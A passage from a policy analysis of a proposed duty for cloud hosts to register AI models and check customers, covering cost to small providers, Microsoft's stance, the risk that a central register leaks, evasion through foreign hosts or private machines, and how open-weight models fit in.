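This difference in cost supports the objection that a monitoring duty would protect the largest cloud companies from competition. Heim and colleagues expect their measures to have only a limited effect on competition because they target customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That reasoning doesn't apply to a duty that also aims to find stolen models, which has to cover much smaller customers.

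Microsoft has reasons both to support and to oppose customer checks. In April 2024 it asked the Commerce Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the proposed checks, according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024). It now wants mandatory but risk-based checks, which is at least consistent with its earlier complaint. NodoZone's *Microsoft propone controles de identidad para la IA en la nube* (2026) says the company is ready to share its tools with smaller providers, and treats the idea that Microsoft would benefit as an interpretation, not a fact.

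Shared tools would lower costs, but small hosts would depend on a competitor for compliance. The European Commission has just designated Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as gatekeepers under EU competition rules, partly because it considers switching between providers difficult. A publicly funded set of tools, or an on-call service shared by ten small hosts, would avoid adding to that dependence. If the ten hosts split the cost of one night shift equally, each would pay $75,000, or 0.8% of revenue in the example above.

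### A central register as a target

Thieves could use a leaked register to find the most valuable weights. If 50 hosts each have a 1% chance a year of leaking their register, an average of half a register leaks each year. If a regulator also holds copies of all 50 and has the same 1% chance of a leak, the expected loss doubles to one register a year. The central copy is also a much more attractive target, because a single break-in exposes all 50 registers.

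The eighth rule in the draft reduces this risk. A daily hash is a few dozen bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the register. If the regulator later inspects the register for 3 March, it can recompute the hash and see whether the host has changed anything since. The hash doesn't prove that the register was accurate that day, so the surprise tests are still necessary.

The regulator would still receive some sensitive details in incident reports. It could delete network addresses once a case is closed and keep the reports on machines with no internet connection.

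### Moving abroad or to private machines

Customers who dislike the duty could rent from a host in another country. Heim and colleagues think their scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it, and Microsoft wants governments to agree on common minimum checks. Egan and Heim warn that a complete ban on Chinese access to US clouds would take business from American companies and push China to rely on its own chips. They prefer checks to a ban, partly because a host can shut off rented chips at any time, while a seller can't take back an exported chip.

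The US can also use its control over advanced chips to influence hosts in other countries. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster, it exempts companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent if the exporter files reports. A similar exemption could reward foreign hosts that keep a register. This pressure would weaken as other countries learn to make comparable chips.

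Operators could also try to avoid the duty by buying their own machines. The draft covers in-house chips above the threshold, so a large developer can't escape it by leaving the cloud. A criminal group with a single eight-chip machine would not be covered. The duty can still make it harder for the group to steal the weights, because it covers the host that holds them.

### Models that anyone can run

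Open-weight models are the hardest case for any duty on hosts, because users can run many of them on their own machines. Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026) reports that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from government testing to spare smaller developers. Smith sees customer checks at cloud companies as extra protection for such models, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

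Those checks can help when an attacker needs a lot of computing power, for example to run thousands of agents at once. They do much less against one agent on one machine. Zorz cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap persists, attackers could soon use their own hardware to run a model as capable as the one a host is guarding today.

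Under the draft, a covered host must still register an open-weight model, and must restrict the model's connections if it is good enough at hacking to count as high-risk. The host can't stop the same model from running elsewhere, but it can keep attacks from coming from its own machines.
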